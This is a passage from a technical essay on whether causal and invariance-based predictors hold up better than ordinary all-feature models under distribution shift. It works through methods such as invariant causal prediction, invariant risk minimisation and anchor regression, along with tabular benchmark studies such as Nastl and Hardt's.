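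At a 95% confidence level, the output includes a non-cause in at most 5% of datasets. This guarantee holds because the true causes form one of the tested subsets, and as long as that subset passes, the output can't contain anything outside it. Only this one test has to be right, so the method needs no correction for the number of subsets. The analyst needn't know what changed between the environments, but the outcome's own mechanism must stay the same. If it changes, or if a hidden confounder affects both the causes and the outcome, the method will often reject every subset and return nothing. An empty output can therefore mean that the environments were too similar or that the outcome's mechanism changed. The analyst can often tell which by checking whether many subsets passed or none did.

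Peters and colleagues tried the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples as one environment and the altered strains as the other. To test a claim that one gene affects another, they held out the strain lacking the first gene and checked whether the second gene's activity in that strain was extreme. Six of the method's eight claims passed this test, compared with at most two of the top eight from any rival method. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time, because 9% of all the gene pairs they could check showed an effect by the same criterion. The method therefore missed nearly all the effects, partly because Peters and colleagues set a very strict threshold.

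Invariant causal prediction was also conservative in simulations. It kept its rate of false claims at or below 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But LiNGAM, which relies on noise that isn't normally distributed, was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 54 of 100 settings, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction.

The guarantee concerns causes, and an incomplete list of causes can make a poor predictor. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes and two symptoms:

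- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

The noise terms and the two causes all have variance 1. Suppose the training environments differ only in X₁. All eight subsets that contain X₁ pass, and the method returns X₁ alone. In the new environment, the mechanisms for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift by t.

| Inputs to the predictor | Mean squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| X₁ (the method's output) | 2 + t² |
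| X₁, X₂ (the causal predictor) | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

A developer who used the method's output as a predictor would do worse than with the ordinary all-feature predictor at every value of t.

### Learning a stable representation

Invariant causal prediction can only choose among the inputs as recorded. That is little help with a photograph, because no single pixel causes a disease or results from it. The number of subsets also doubles with every input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019, which learns its own features Φ(X) from the raw inputs. The condition is that one final predictor, w, must be the best possible one for those features in every environment:

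minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) for every environment e

Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ means that w takes the features as its input. Choosing a subset of the inputs is the special case where Φ keeps only some columns.

Checking the condition exactly would require solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. Multiply the model's prediction f by a number w. If f is already well scaled in an environment, moving w slightly away from 1 doesn't reduce the error there. The penalty is the squared slope of the error at w = 1, which for squared error is

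(2 · Eₑ[f · (Y − f)])²

The toxin example shows that invariant risk minimisation can miss the causal predictor. If the environments differ only in mean exposure, the all-feature predictor meets the method's condition and has a lower error than the causal predictor, so the method returns the all-feature predictor. Kostin and colleagues report that the method also returns the ordinary all-feature predictor in their example, where that predictor's error grows without limit as t increases.

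Changing the symptom's mechanism between the training environments does not always help. Let the variance of exposure be 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the noise in the symptom score have variance 1 and 1.5. If we predict damage from the symptom score alone, the best multiplier is Var(Y)/Var(X₂):

- 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3 in one environment
- 3 / (3 + 1.5) = 2/3 in the other

The symptom therefore meets the condition on its own. Its errors in the two environments are 0.67 and 1, an average of 0.83, while the causal predictor's error is 1 in both. No other linear predictor that meets the condition has a lower average error, so the method uses the symptom and ignores the cause. If a policy later moves the symptom score by d, the error rises by 4d²/9. Invariant causal prediction would reject the symptom here because the variance of the errors differs between the environments. I chose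 these numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, but similar solutions that mix the two inputs exist for a range of other values.

More inputs allow more such solutions. The penalty is zero when Eₑ[f · (Y − f)] = 0 in every environment, which gives one equation per environment. A linear predictor with ten inputs has ten coefficients, so with three environments, a large family of predictors usually satisfies all the equations. Training then picks the one with the lowest error, which will generally use the symptoms. A network that fits every training record exactly has f = Y on all of them, so its penalty is zero whatever features it uses.

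### Protecting against shifts of limited size

The methods so far look for a relation that doesn't change at all. But as the toxin example showed, if the symptom offset has a known limit, a compromise between the causal and all-feature predictors has a lower worst-case error than either. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, find such a compromise from data. An anchor is a variable from outside the system, such as the hospital or the year, that shifts the other variables. If the anchor is the environment, anchor regression minimises

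(average variance of the errors within an environment) + γ · (average squared mean error of an environment)

With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the solution is least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes predictions that are too high on average in one environment and too low in another.

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is −1 in one environment and +1 in the other, and H is a hidden confounder:

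- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but confounding makes the least-squares coefficient larger. The anchor regression coefficient is 1 + 2/(2 + γ). The table gives the error when a new environment shifts X by different amounts.

| Weight γ | Coefficient | Shift of 1 (as in training) | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
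| 0 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Least squares does best when shifts stay as small as in training, the causal coefficient does best when they are four times as large, and anchor regression with γ = 5 does best in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the largest error under shifts in the directions seen in training, up to √γ times their training size. Setting γ = 5 therefore protects against shifts in those directions up to about 2.2 times as large as in training.

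In the toxin example, suppose the symptom score is δ too high in one training environment and δ too low in the other. Anchor regression then gives the symptom a weight of 1/(2 + γδ²). This is the earlier compromise, 1/(2 + D²), with γδ² in place of D². The developer has to know how much larger future shifts might be, but not which input is unstable.

Anchor regression reduces the weight of inputs that shift between environments without a matching shift in the outcome, whether those inputs are causes or effects of the outcome. If clinics have differently calibrated exposure meters, the weight on recorded exposure falls to zero as γ grows, and the predictor relies on the symptom alone. That is the right response to unreliable meters, which a causal predictor has no protection against. But anchor regression offers no protection against a kind of shift that never occurred in training, such as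 a change of meter when all the training clinics used the same one.

With γ = ∞, the solution is the causal coefficient only if the environments vary enough and affect the outcome only through the inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also allow environments that change the outcome or a hidden confounder directly. The causal effect may then be impossible to recover, but the guarantee still holds. In one of their examples, the hidden confounder shifts, and the causal coefficient has a larger error than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift they plot. A rise in the confounder raises both X and Y, so a coefficient that includes some of the confounding predicts part of the extra rise in Y.

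Econometricians used the same family of estimates decades earlier, under the name k-class estimators. They started from an estimate of a causal effect that could vary greatly from sample to sample and moved it towards least squares to make it more stable. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that anchor regression is also called causal regularisation because it moves least squares in the opposite direction, towards the causal coefficient.

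Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called DRIG, which also uses differences in variance. It requires a reference environment in which the variables are disturbed least, and minimises

(error in the reference environment) + γ · (average excess error across the environments)

An environment's excess error is its error minus the reference environment's. The solution is the least-squares fit to the reference environment when γ = 0 and to the pooled data when γ = 1. As γ grows, the solution approaches the causal coefficients if the environments disturb all the inputs but not the outcome or hidden variables.

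In one example from the DRIG paper, the true coefficient is 2, and a second environment adds a random disturbance with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to the input. Least squares on the pooled data gives 2.31. With γ = 5, anchor regression gives 2.24 and DRIG gives 2.12, because most of the disturbance is in the variance, which anchor regression penalises no more heavily than least squares does. In another example, the second environment also disturbs the outcome. The causal coefficient's error then grows with the disturbance, and DRIG does better than every alternative in the paper's comparison.

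Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop both the reference environment and the assumption that the data come from a linear causal system. They use two environments and add a penalty, with weight γ, that pulls the pooled least-squares solution towards a limit. With a single input, this limit is

(E₁[XY] − E₂[XY]) / (E₁[X²] − E₂[X²])

The subtraction removes whatever the environments have in common. In Shen and colleagues' example, the true coefficient is 2 and confounding adds 0.5 to E[XY] in both environments, so it cancels, leaving 2.5/1.25 = 2. If the confounding differs between the environments, it doesn't cancel and the limit is not causal. Even then, Berarducci and colleagues show that the fitted predictor has the lowest worst-case error among linear predictors for new environments whose variances and covariances stay within a range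 set by the training data and γ.

None of the three methods determines the value of γ. Berarducci and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the new environment, the choice has to come from expert knowledge, because it expresses a belief about how large future shifts will be.

### Drawing the expected changes on a graph

A developer with only one dataset can instead use knowledge of what is likely to change, and record it in a selection diagram. This is a causal graph with an extra node, S, and an arrow from S to every variable whose mechanism may differ in the new environment. A set of inputs is safe if S gives no further information about the outcome once we know those inputs. The developer can check this from the arrows alone with d-separation, a rule for deciding whether the known variables block every path between two nodes.

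In the example from Kostin and colleagues with two causes and two symptoms, S points to X₁, X₂ and X₃. Knowing the causes, X₁ and X₂, blocks the paths that run from S through them to the outcome. Both S and the outcome affect the symptom X₃, so a high X₃ could reflect either a high outcome or a change in the symptom's mechanism. Knowing X₃ therefore links S to the outcome, and the developer must leave it out. X₄ has no arrow from S and can stay. The resulting predictor has an error of 1/2 for every t, half that of the causal predictor. When there are no hidden confounders, the general rule is to drop each effect of the outcome whose mechanism may change, along with everything downstream of it, and keep the rest.

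When there are hidden confounders, there may be no useful safe set of inputs. In the dusty-trades example, suppose a tobacco tax changes who smokes. The risk among smokers depends on the share of them who work in dusty trades, P(U | smoking), which the tax may change. Dropping smoking as an input doesn't help, because the overall cancer rate depends on how many people smoke, which the tax may also change.

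The surgery estimator keeps smoking as an input but cuts the arrows into it. It predicts the risk a person would have if somebody had set their smoking status from outside, written do(smoking):

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(cancer | smoking, U) · P(U)

This formula uses P(U), the share of each kind of workplace in the whole population, whereas the ordinary risk among smokers uses P(U | smoking). The tax leaves P(U) unchanged, so the developer gets the same answer from data gathered before or after it. Fitting the formula directly requires training data that record where people work, but a doctor using the predictor doesn't need to know where a patient works. The formula's answer may differ from the actual risk among smokers after the tax, and it goes out of date if the dusty workplaces close.

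These methods depend on a correct graph. Kostin and colleagues note that data from the old environment, however plentiful, cannot on its own show which relations will hold in the new one. If the developer wrongly leaves out the arrow from S to a symptom, the mistake can't be detected from the training data. Even a complete and correct graph may not determine which set of inputs to use, because with hidden confounders the number of largest safe sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

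### Choosing among candidates with a few new outcomes

A developer who knows only part of the graph, or who keeps every subset that passed the invariance tests, has a list of candidate predictors. A few labelled records from the new environment can help to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues study how many are needed when the models are linear and the old dataset is large.

Their procedure first trains a model on the new records alone and discards the candidates that differ too much from it, which guards against doing worse than that model. It then repeatedly averages the remaining candidates and discards those far from the average. With n new records and M remaining candidates, the procedure matches the best candidate if every other candidate's error is higher by at least about log(M)/n. This assumes that the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor and that n exceeds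 a minimum that grows with the number of inputs.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that if the errors of two candidates differ by less than about 1/n, no method can reliably do as well as the better one. Whether the factor log(M) is necessary with more than two candidates remains open. The results leave out constant factors, so they show how the required number of records grows but not what it is.

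The usual approach, picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new records, has a weaker guarantee that covers only gaps of about √(log(M)/n) or more. To halve the smallest gap it can detect, a developer may need four times as many records, compared with twice as many for the procedure.

The table of errors for the two causes and two symptoms shows the effect of the shift's size. With t = 3, the all-feature predictor has an error of 1.33 and the predictor with X₁, X₂ and X₄ has an error of 0.5, so a few records are enough to identify the worse one. With t = 1, the errors are 0.44 and 0.50, so the all-feature predictor is the better choice, but the gap is 15 times smaller and detecting it takes about 15 times as many records. The two are equally good at t ≈ 1.2, and near that point the developer can't tell them apart but also loses little by choosing wrongly. Causal knowledge is therefore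 most useful when shifts are large. But a large shift only helps to separate stable candidates from unstable ones, since the causal predictor's error exceeds that of the best stable candidate by 1/2 at every t.

In simulations of this example, the procedure followed the all-feature predictor when shifts were small and settled on X₁, X₂ and X₄ when they were large, even when it started from all 16 subsets. With medium shifts and only four new records, it did worse than the stable predictor that uses those three features, and adding candidates widened the gap. Increasing the number of new records to eight removed much of the gap.

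Kostin and colleagues also ran experiments on a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with a lamp, polarising filters and light sensors, in which the true causes are known. They trained on three environments and tested on another with a strong shift. Ordinary training on the pooled data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Their procedure had a low error with few new records, and it began to outperform picking the best-scoring candidate as the number of records grew.

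In a second test, models learned to predict the lamp's brightness from photographs taken with three camera settings. Invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training produced very similar models, and both had high errors. Kostin and colleagues blame the lack of variety among the settings and the flexibility of the image features. For a third test, they used the activity of ten human genes. They had no causal knowledge to narrow the search, so they started from all 512 possible subsets of predictors. Hidden confounding was so strong that invariant causal prediction accepted none of them.

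### How many environments, and how different

The number of environments matters less than what differs between them. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariant causal prediction finds all the causes if each input is disturbed alone in some environment. Two environments are also enough if the second disturbs all the inputs at once, by random amounts that vary between records. In some causal graphs, disturbing a single well-placed cause is enough.

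Methods that use only differences in averages need more environments, because each additional environment shifts the inputs in only one new direction. Recovering the causal coefficients of 20 inputs therefore requires at least 21 environments. Shen and colleagues avoid this by using variances, since a second environment can change the variance of every input. The limit solution of Berarducci and colleagues is likewise unique only if the two environments differ in every direction of the inputs. Data from a hundred hospitals with the same software and treatment guidelines may be less informative about a change of software than data from two hospitals with different systems.

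Adding environments can also make invariant causal prediction fail, because the method needs the inputs to vary while the outcome's mechanism stays the same. In real data, places that differ in one respect tend to differ in others, and Liu and colleagues attributed most large losses of accuracy in American census and traffic data to changes in P(Y|X). Each additional hospital brings more variation in the inputs, but also another chance that the outcome's mechanism differs. If it does, even the true causes fail the invariance test. Peters and colleagues suggest a looser rule that accepts a subset of inputs if its relation to the outcome is stable in all but a few environments.

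Developers can sometimes create environments by splitting one dataset, but the variable they split on must not be an effect of the outcome. They can split patients by year of admission, for example, but splitting lung cancer data by weight loss, an effect of the cancer, would change the relation between smoking and cancer, as in the weight-loss clinic example.

In October 2026, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, proposed a method that needs only one dataset and no such variable. They assume that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor's average squared error is then the same for high and low predictions. Keeping only the records with predictions below some threshold creates a synthetic environment, in which the causal predictor's average error should not change.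 Yang and colleagues measure how much a predictor's error changes across all such thresholds and add this to the ordinary error as a penalty.

Predictors other than the causal one can pass the same check. In the toxin example, the all-feature predictor predicts X₁ + (N₁ + N₂)/2, with error (N₁ − N₂)/2. If the noise is normally distributed with equal variance, N₁ − N₂ is independent of N₁ + N₂, so the average squared error is the same at every predicted value. The all-feature predictor therefore has no penalty and a lower error than the causal one. Yang and colleagues need a further condition to single out the causal predictor.

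The synthetic environments also change P(X) but not P(Y|X), so they can't show what happens when a new policy alters a symptom. The noise assumption rarely suits yes-or-no outcomes such as sepsis or loan default. If the true risk is p, the expected squared error of a correct prediction is p(1 − p), which is larger for a risk of 50% than for one of 5%, so the causal predictor itself would fail the check.

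In simulations that met their assumptions, Yang and colleagues' method recovered the causal predictor and stayed accurate when the effects of the outcome changed. On gene activity data from several real environments, combining their penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

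## Benchmark comparisons of causal and ordinary predictors

On real data, methods that search for stable relations have rarely beaten ordinary training, which pools the environments and minimises the average error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each with several environments. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best published results on all seven. The paper also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since a developer can't tune a model on an environment nobody has seen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed, the test software from the 2020 study, allows pre-trained networks and may let information about the test environment leak into the scores. A network already trained on a huge stock of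 photographs may have seen pictures like those in the supposedly new environment.

In 2023, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* extended the comparison to 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables. None of its 19 methods consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, three standard programs that combine many decision trees. Methods designed for robustness, including invariant risk minimisation, slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new environments, but mostly because they were less accurate in the old ones. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes similar results from two other benchmarks. None of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training on Wild-Time, which covers changes over time, and none of ten did on Wild-Tab, which covers numerical outcomes.

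These benchmarks compared training algorithms, most of which could use every input. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt compared sets of inputs instead, testing whether a model restricted to inputs that cause the outcome does better in a new environment than one that uses them all.

### Sorting the inputs

Nastl and Hardt used 16 yes-or-no tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They consulted published research, government sources and a doctor, then sorted each task's inputs into groups. An input counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may also affect. Five tasks also had anticausal inputs.

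The diabetes task comes from an American telephone health survey with about 1.4 million usable records. Models learned from white respondents to predict who has a diabetes diagnosis, and the new environment consisted of respondents of other races. The 25 inputs divide as follows:

- Causal (4): education, sex, marital status, and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes.
- Added in the arguably causal set (13): items such as body mass index, income, exercise, diet, drinking and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.
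- Anticausal (6): high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, a past stroke, heart disease and health insurance.
- Other (2): state and year.

The causal set was often a small part of the table.

| Task | New environment | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Respondents who are not white | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
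| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Correct answer in an online learning tool | Ten other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each task and each of the three sets, Nastl and Hardt tried 12 algorithms, or 23 if the training data contained several usable environments. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm, for a total of 42,000 models. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the old environments, so the tuning used no information from the new environment.

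### All-feature predictors did at least as well everywhere

On all 16 tasks, the best models with all inputs were at least as accurate as the best causal models, within the margin of error, in both old and new environments. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the strictly causal set on every task. On seven tasks, causal models lost significantly more accuracy in the new environment than models with all inputs did. They lost less only on the task of predicting death in hospital, because they predicted that everyone would survive.

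On seven of the 16 tasks, causal predictors predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In the smoking example, smoking alone never puts the cancer risk above one half, so the causal predictor always predicts "no cancer", which is right for 97.2% of people. The all-feature predictor predicts "cancer" for smokers who are losing weight and is right for 97.5%. If earlier treatment then halves weight loss among the sick, the all-feature predictor's accuracy falls to 96.9%, below the causal predictor's. The two predictors give some patients very different risks, but their accuracies never differ by more than 0.3 points. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it, and their conclusions held.

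The results for anticausal inputs are the most surprising. Alone, they did no better than a constant answer in the old environments, and on two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment on all five. The smoking example can also explain why an effect of the outcome can be unreliable alone but reliable when combined with the causes. When more people smoke, a model that uses only weight loss goes wrong, but one that uses both weight loss and smoking does not.

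On the eight tasks with enough environments, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, which look for stable relations, never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction returned causes for only one of six tasks. Two older algorithms, which infer causal graphs from patterns of independence, identified only one cause of diabetes, high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt classify as an effect of diabetes. Another algorithm identified only one cause of unemployment, being born in South Dakota.

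Some of the sorting was bound to be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt trained about 460,000 further models, most of them to check whether sorting errors could have produced the result. They removed each causal input in turn, and separately added each remaining input to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs for each of 14 tasks. ASSISTments, the online learning tool, was the only task where any subsets significantly beat the full set in the new environment, and those subsets all lacked the skill that the question tests.

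That exception doesn't favour causal predictors, because the skill a question tests is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result, but they note that the mix of skills differed greatly between the old and new schools. A model may have had too few examples of the skills the new schools practise, in which case its estimates for those skills would have been poor even if the true relation was the same everywhere.

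### Were the shifts too mild?

Theory favours causal predictors when changes are large, so the benchmark shifts may have been too small. Nastl and Hardt tested this with simulated data, shifting the outcome, the inputs or hidden confounders by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. As in the toxin example, using all inputs gave the best predictions unless a strong shift affected the anticausal inputs alone, in which case causal inputs did better.

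TableShift selects tasks on which well-tuned models lose a significant amount of accuracy, from 1.3 points for income to 34.5 for ASSISTments. But a large loss of accuracy does not imply a large shift in the anticausal inputs. In the diabetes task, a model that always answers "no diabetes" loses 4.7 points in the new environment because the condition is more common there. TableShift's tuned model lost 4.5 points. Across the tasks, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in how common the outcome was. So the shifts were often large by some measure, but the shift in the anticausal inputs, the only one that would favour causal predictors, may have been mild.

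### Were causes missing or mislabelled?

The random subsets are a useful check on labelling because they don't depend on anyone's view of what causes what. However, they are a small fraction of the possible subsets. For the income task, which has 23 inputs, the study tried 500 of more than eight million.

Missing causes are a more serious problem, because relabelling can't supply them. The diabetes table has no column for age, although diabetes becomes much more common as people get older. High blood pressure and strokes do too, so these anticausal inputs may have helped partly by standing in for age. In the intensive-care tasks, the five causal inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The worst-case proof requires all the direct causes of death, but these inputs include nothing about the patient's illness.

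The arguably causal set is therefore the fairer test of the idea, and it did much better. Its loss of accuracy in the new environment was indistinguishable from that of the full set on 15 of 16 tasks. Reddy and colleagues ran five methods on TableShift datasets with the same three input sets. The table gives their average accuracy in new environments, in percent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
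|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst environment's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (evens out the error across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, the most accurate method, using the strictly causal set lowers accuracy by seven points, but using the arguably causal set lowers it by only 0.3. Three of the five methods did slightly better without the inputs that nobody considers causes. These figures are averages over a few randomly chosen settings rather than results from tuned models, so the small differences may not be meaningful. Still, the results suggest that most of the causal predictors' deficit came from a very strict definition of "causal" and much less from leaving out symptoms and other non-causes.

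### Were the environments reweightings of one another?

Nastl and Hardt offer their own simple explanation. If each environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others, so a model that comes close to it on the old data needs no causal knowledge to do well on new data. Standard tree-based models often come that close on tables with few inputs.

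The argument is valid if the mix of people changes only in their inputs, which is a covariate shift. It fails if, among people with the same inputs, some outcomes become more common, because P(Y|X) then changes. Liu and colleagues attributed most large losses of accuracy in American census and traffic data to changes in P(Y|X). Four of the 16 tasks use the same census survey.

Accuracy can hide a conditional shift, however, because the best yes-or-no answer changes only if the risk crosses 50%. If the risk for some group rises from 10% to 30%, "no" is still the best answer, but a doctor or lender who relies on the predicted risk would be badly misled. The explanation may therefore fit the benchmark's accuracy scores better than it fits the underlying risks.

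### Did hidden confounders shift?

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of all-feature predictors to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For food stamps, one possible confounder is a state's economic policy, which can affect both household income and who receives help.

In the earlier example, a hidden confounder U raised both exposure (X₁ = U + N₀) and damage (Y = X₁ + U + N₁). Adding a column W = U + N₂ shows why non-causal inputs would be useful in this case. W reflects U but has no effect on the damage. As before, U and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors before and after two different changes.

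| Predictor | No change | U rises by 3 | A new rule raises exposure by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of exposure: X₁ | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Regression on exposure: 1.5·X₁ | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Regression on exposure and W: (4·X₁ + W)/3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

When the hidden variable shifts, the true causal effect gives by far the worst predictions, as in a similar example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues. The column W is a proxy, meaning that it improves predictions, here under both changes, although it causes nothing. But if a software change adds b to every W, the error increases by b²/9.

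Reddy and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. In one simulation, ordinary regression, invariant risk minimisation, VREx and group DRO all learned a slope with the wrong sign. A regression that also received summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of the input, recovered the right sign. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further, as did adding more.

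Their theory is more ambitious. It uses mutual information, I(A;B), the amount that knowing A reveals about B. For features Φ, an environment E and a prediction Ŷ, they state that under hidden confounding

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Φ;Y|E) − I(Φ;Y|Ŷ)

The left side is the information the prediction gives about the outcome. The right side is the information the features give about the outcome within environments, minus whatever the prediction fails to use. If this is correct, a feature's stability across environments has no value of its own, and a developer should learn relations specific to each environment. The general formula has four more terms for different kinds of shift, and Reddy and colleagues argue that these cancel.

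The extra terms do not always cancel. Suppose there are two equally common environments, and a hidden variable makes an input and the outcome each "yes" for 90% of people in one environment and 10% in the other. Within each environment, the input has almost no effect on the outcome. In the pooled data, the input matches the outcome for 82% of people and carries about 0.32 bits of information about it, but the right side of the formula is close to zero. Reddy and colleagues report that the extra terms came close to cancelling in many of their real datasets, so the formula may be a fair approximation for those datasets.

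Their evidence that hidden confounders shift in real data is also weaker than they suggest. They estimated the information that the environment carries about the inputs and the outcome in eight TableShift datasets, and found every type of shift in all of them. For conditional shift, I(Y;E|X), they give values of about 2 in seven of the eight. These can't be right, because nothing can reveal more than one bit about a yes-or-no outcome. The quantities must also satisfy

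I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y)

If the other three figures are correct, conditional shift is still present in every dataset but far smaller, ranging from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance. A mixture of shifts also doesn't prove that a hidden confounder changed, because a change in the population together with a change in the outcome's own mechanism would look the same.

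The proxy argument still holds despite these objections, and it explains results that the other explanations leave out. Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal inputs one at a time to see which ones mattered in new environments. The inputs that mattered included the state a person lives in, for predicting high blood pressure, and the hospital, for predicting sepsis. Neither is likely to cause the disease directly, but both contain information about people's circumstances that the other inputs lack.

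If relations differ between environments, adapting a model may work better than looking for one that never needs adapting. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, wrote out each row of a census table as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on these. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled records from the new state. For predicting public health insurance coverage, this raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points across the 500 worst pairs. They did not test invariance methods, which need several training environments, so the study doesn't show how those would have compared.

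### Models pre-trained on simulated causal systems

Since these benchmarks appeared, tabular foundation models have become serious rivals to tree-based models. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a vast number of tables. Given a new table of labelled records, it predicts the labels of further rows without retraining. Many of these models are pretrained on artificial tables generated by random structural causal models, so they might cope better with shifts.

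*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: loan repayment, lead in children's blood, and voting. It reports AUROC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 between old and new environments, and no inherent advantage in robustness for these models. Models that did better in the old environment tended to do better in the new one, as with older methods. Mitra, which learned from a mixture of structural causal models and decision trees, lost the most on loan repayment.

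The study's comparison between kinds of pre-training is hard to interpret because it groups Google's TabFM with models pre-trained on real tables, but elsewhere describes it as trained on artificial tables from structural causal models. The study also doesn't vary the inputs, so it can't show whether a foundation model would benefit from having only causes as inputs. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* that these models work largely by retrieving similar rows from the table they receive, which would make them depend on the correlations in that table.

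### Whether the benchmarks are fair to causal methods

Defenders of causal methods can reply that these benchmarks lack the shifts the methods are built for. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. The correlation is similar in two environments and reversed in a third. Standard methods were accurate in the first two but failed badly in the third. Adding another environment in which colour agreed with the label did not close this gap, but adding a second reversed environment brought the worst score close to the typical one. Benchmark results can therefore depend on which environments the designers included.

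The 16 tasks give this reply some support. They all compare groups of people, places or institutions, such as white and non-white respondents or patients with different insurance. Some of the places have different policies, but no task compares records from before and after a change of rule, software or instrument. In the toxin example, only such changes could favour the causal predictor. Nastl and Hardt's results are fairly direct evidence for a developer who expects a different population, but much weaker evidence for one who expects a new treatment guideline.

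Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why causal methods do worse than ordinary predictors on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually aren't enough to identify the stable inputs, and even when they are, those inputs may predict the outcome poorly. Benchmarks with better-chosen shifts would not solve either problem for a developer with ordinary data.

Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods may succeed on other data, but they conclude that the methods' proponents bear the burden of proof and should supply real datasets on which the methods work. This seems right for anyone who recommends dropping useful inputs, since doing so reduces accuracy immediately, while the benefit depends on a shift that may never come. This does not mean that all inputs are safe under untested changes.

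Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest two places to look. The first is a model that used records from 78 hospitals to predict death from pneumonia and find patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. That relation would fail for asthmatics treated at home, but restricting the model to causes would not remove it, since asthma is a plausible cause of death. The remedy is to estimate the risk without intensive care, which is a different use of causal modelling. The second is the change of record software in Boston, but that repair worked without anyone sorting inputs into causes and effects.

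Causal methods have had some reported successes on real data. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for a causal method on wildlife photographs from different locations. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes an intensive-care model that uses only direct causes and reports high accuracy on patients aged 76 and over after training on younger ones. However, a split by age mainly changes the population, which does not necessarily harm a predictor that uses all features either.

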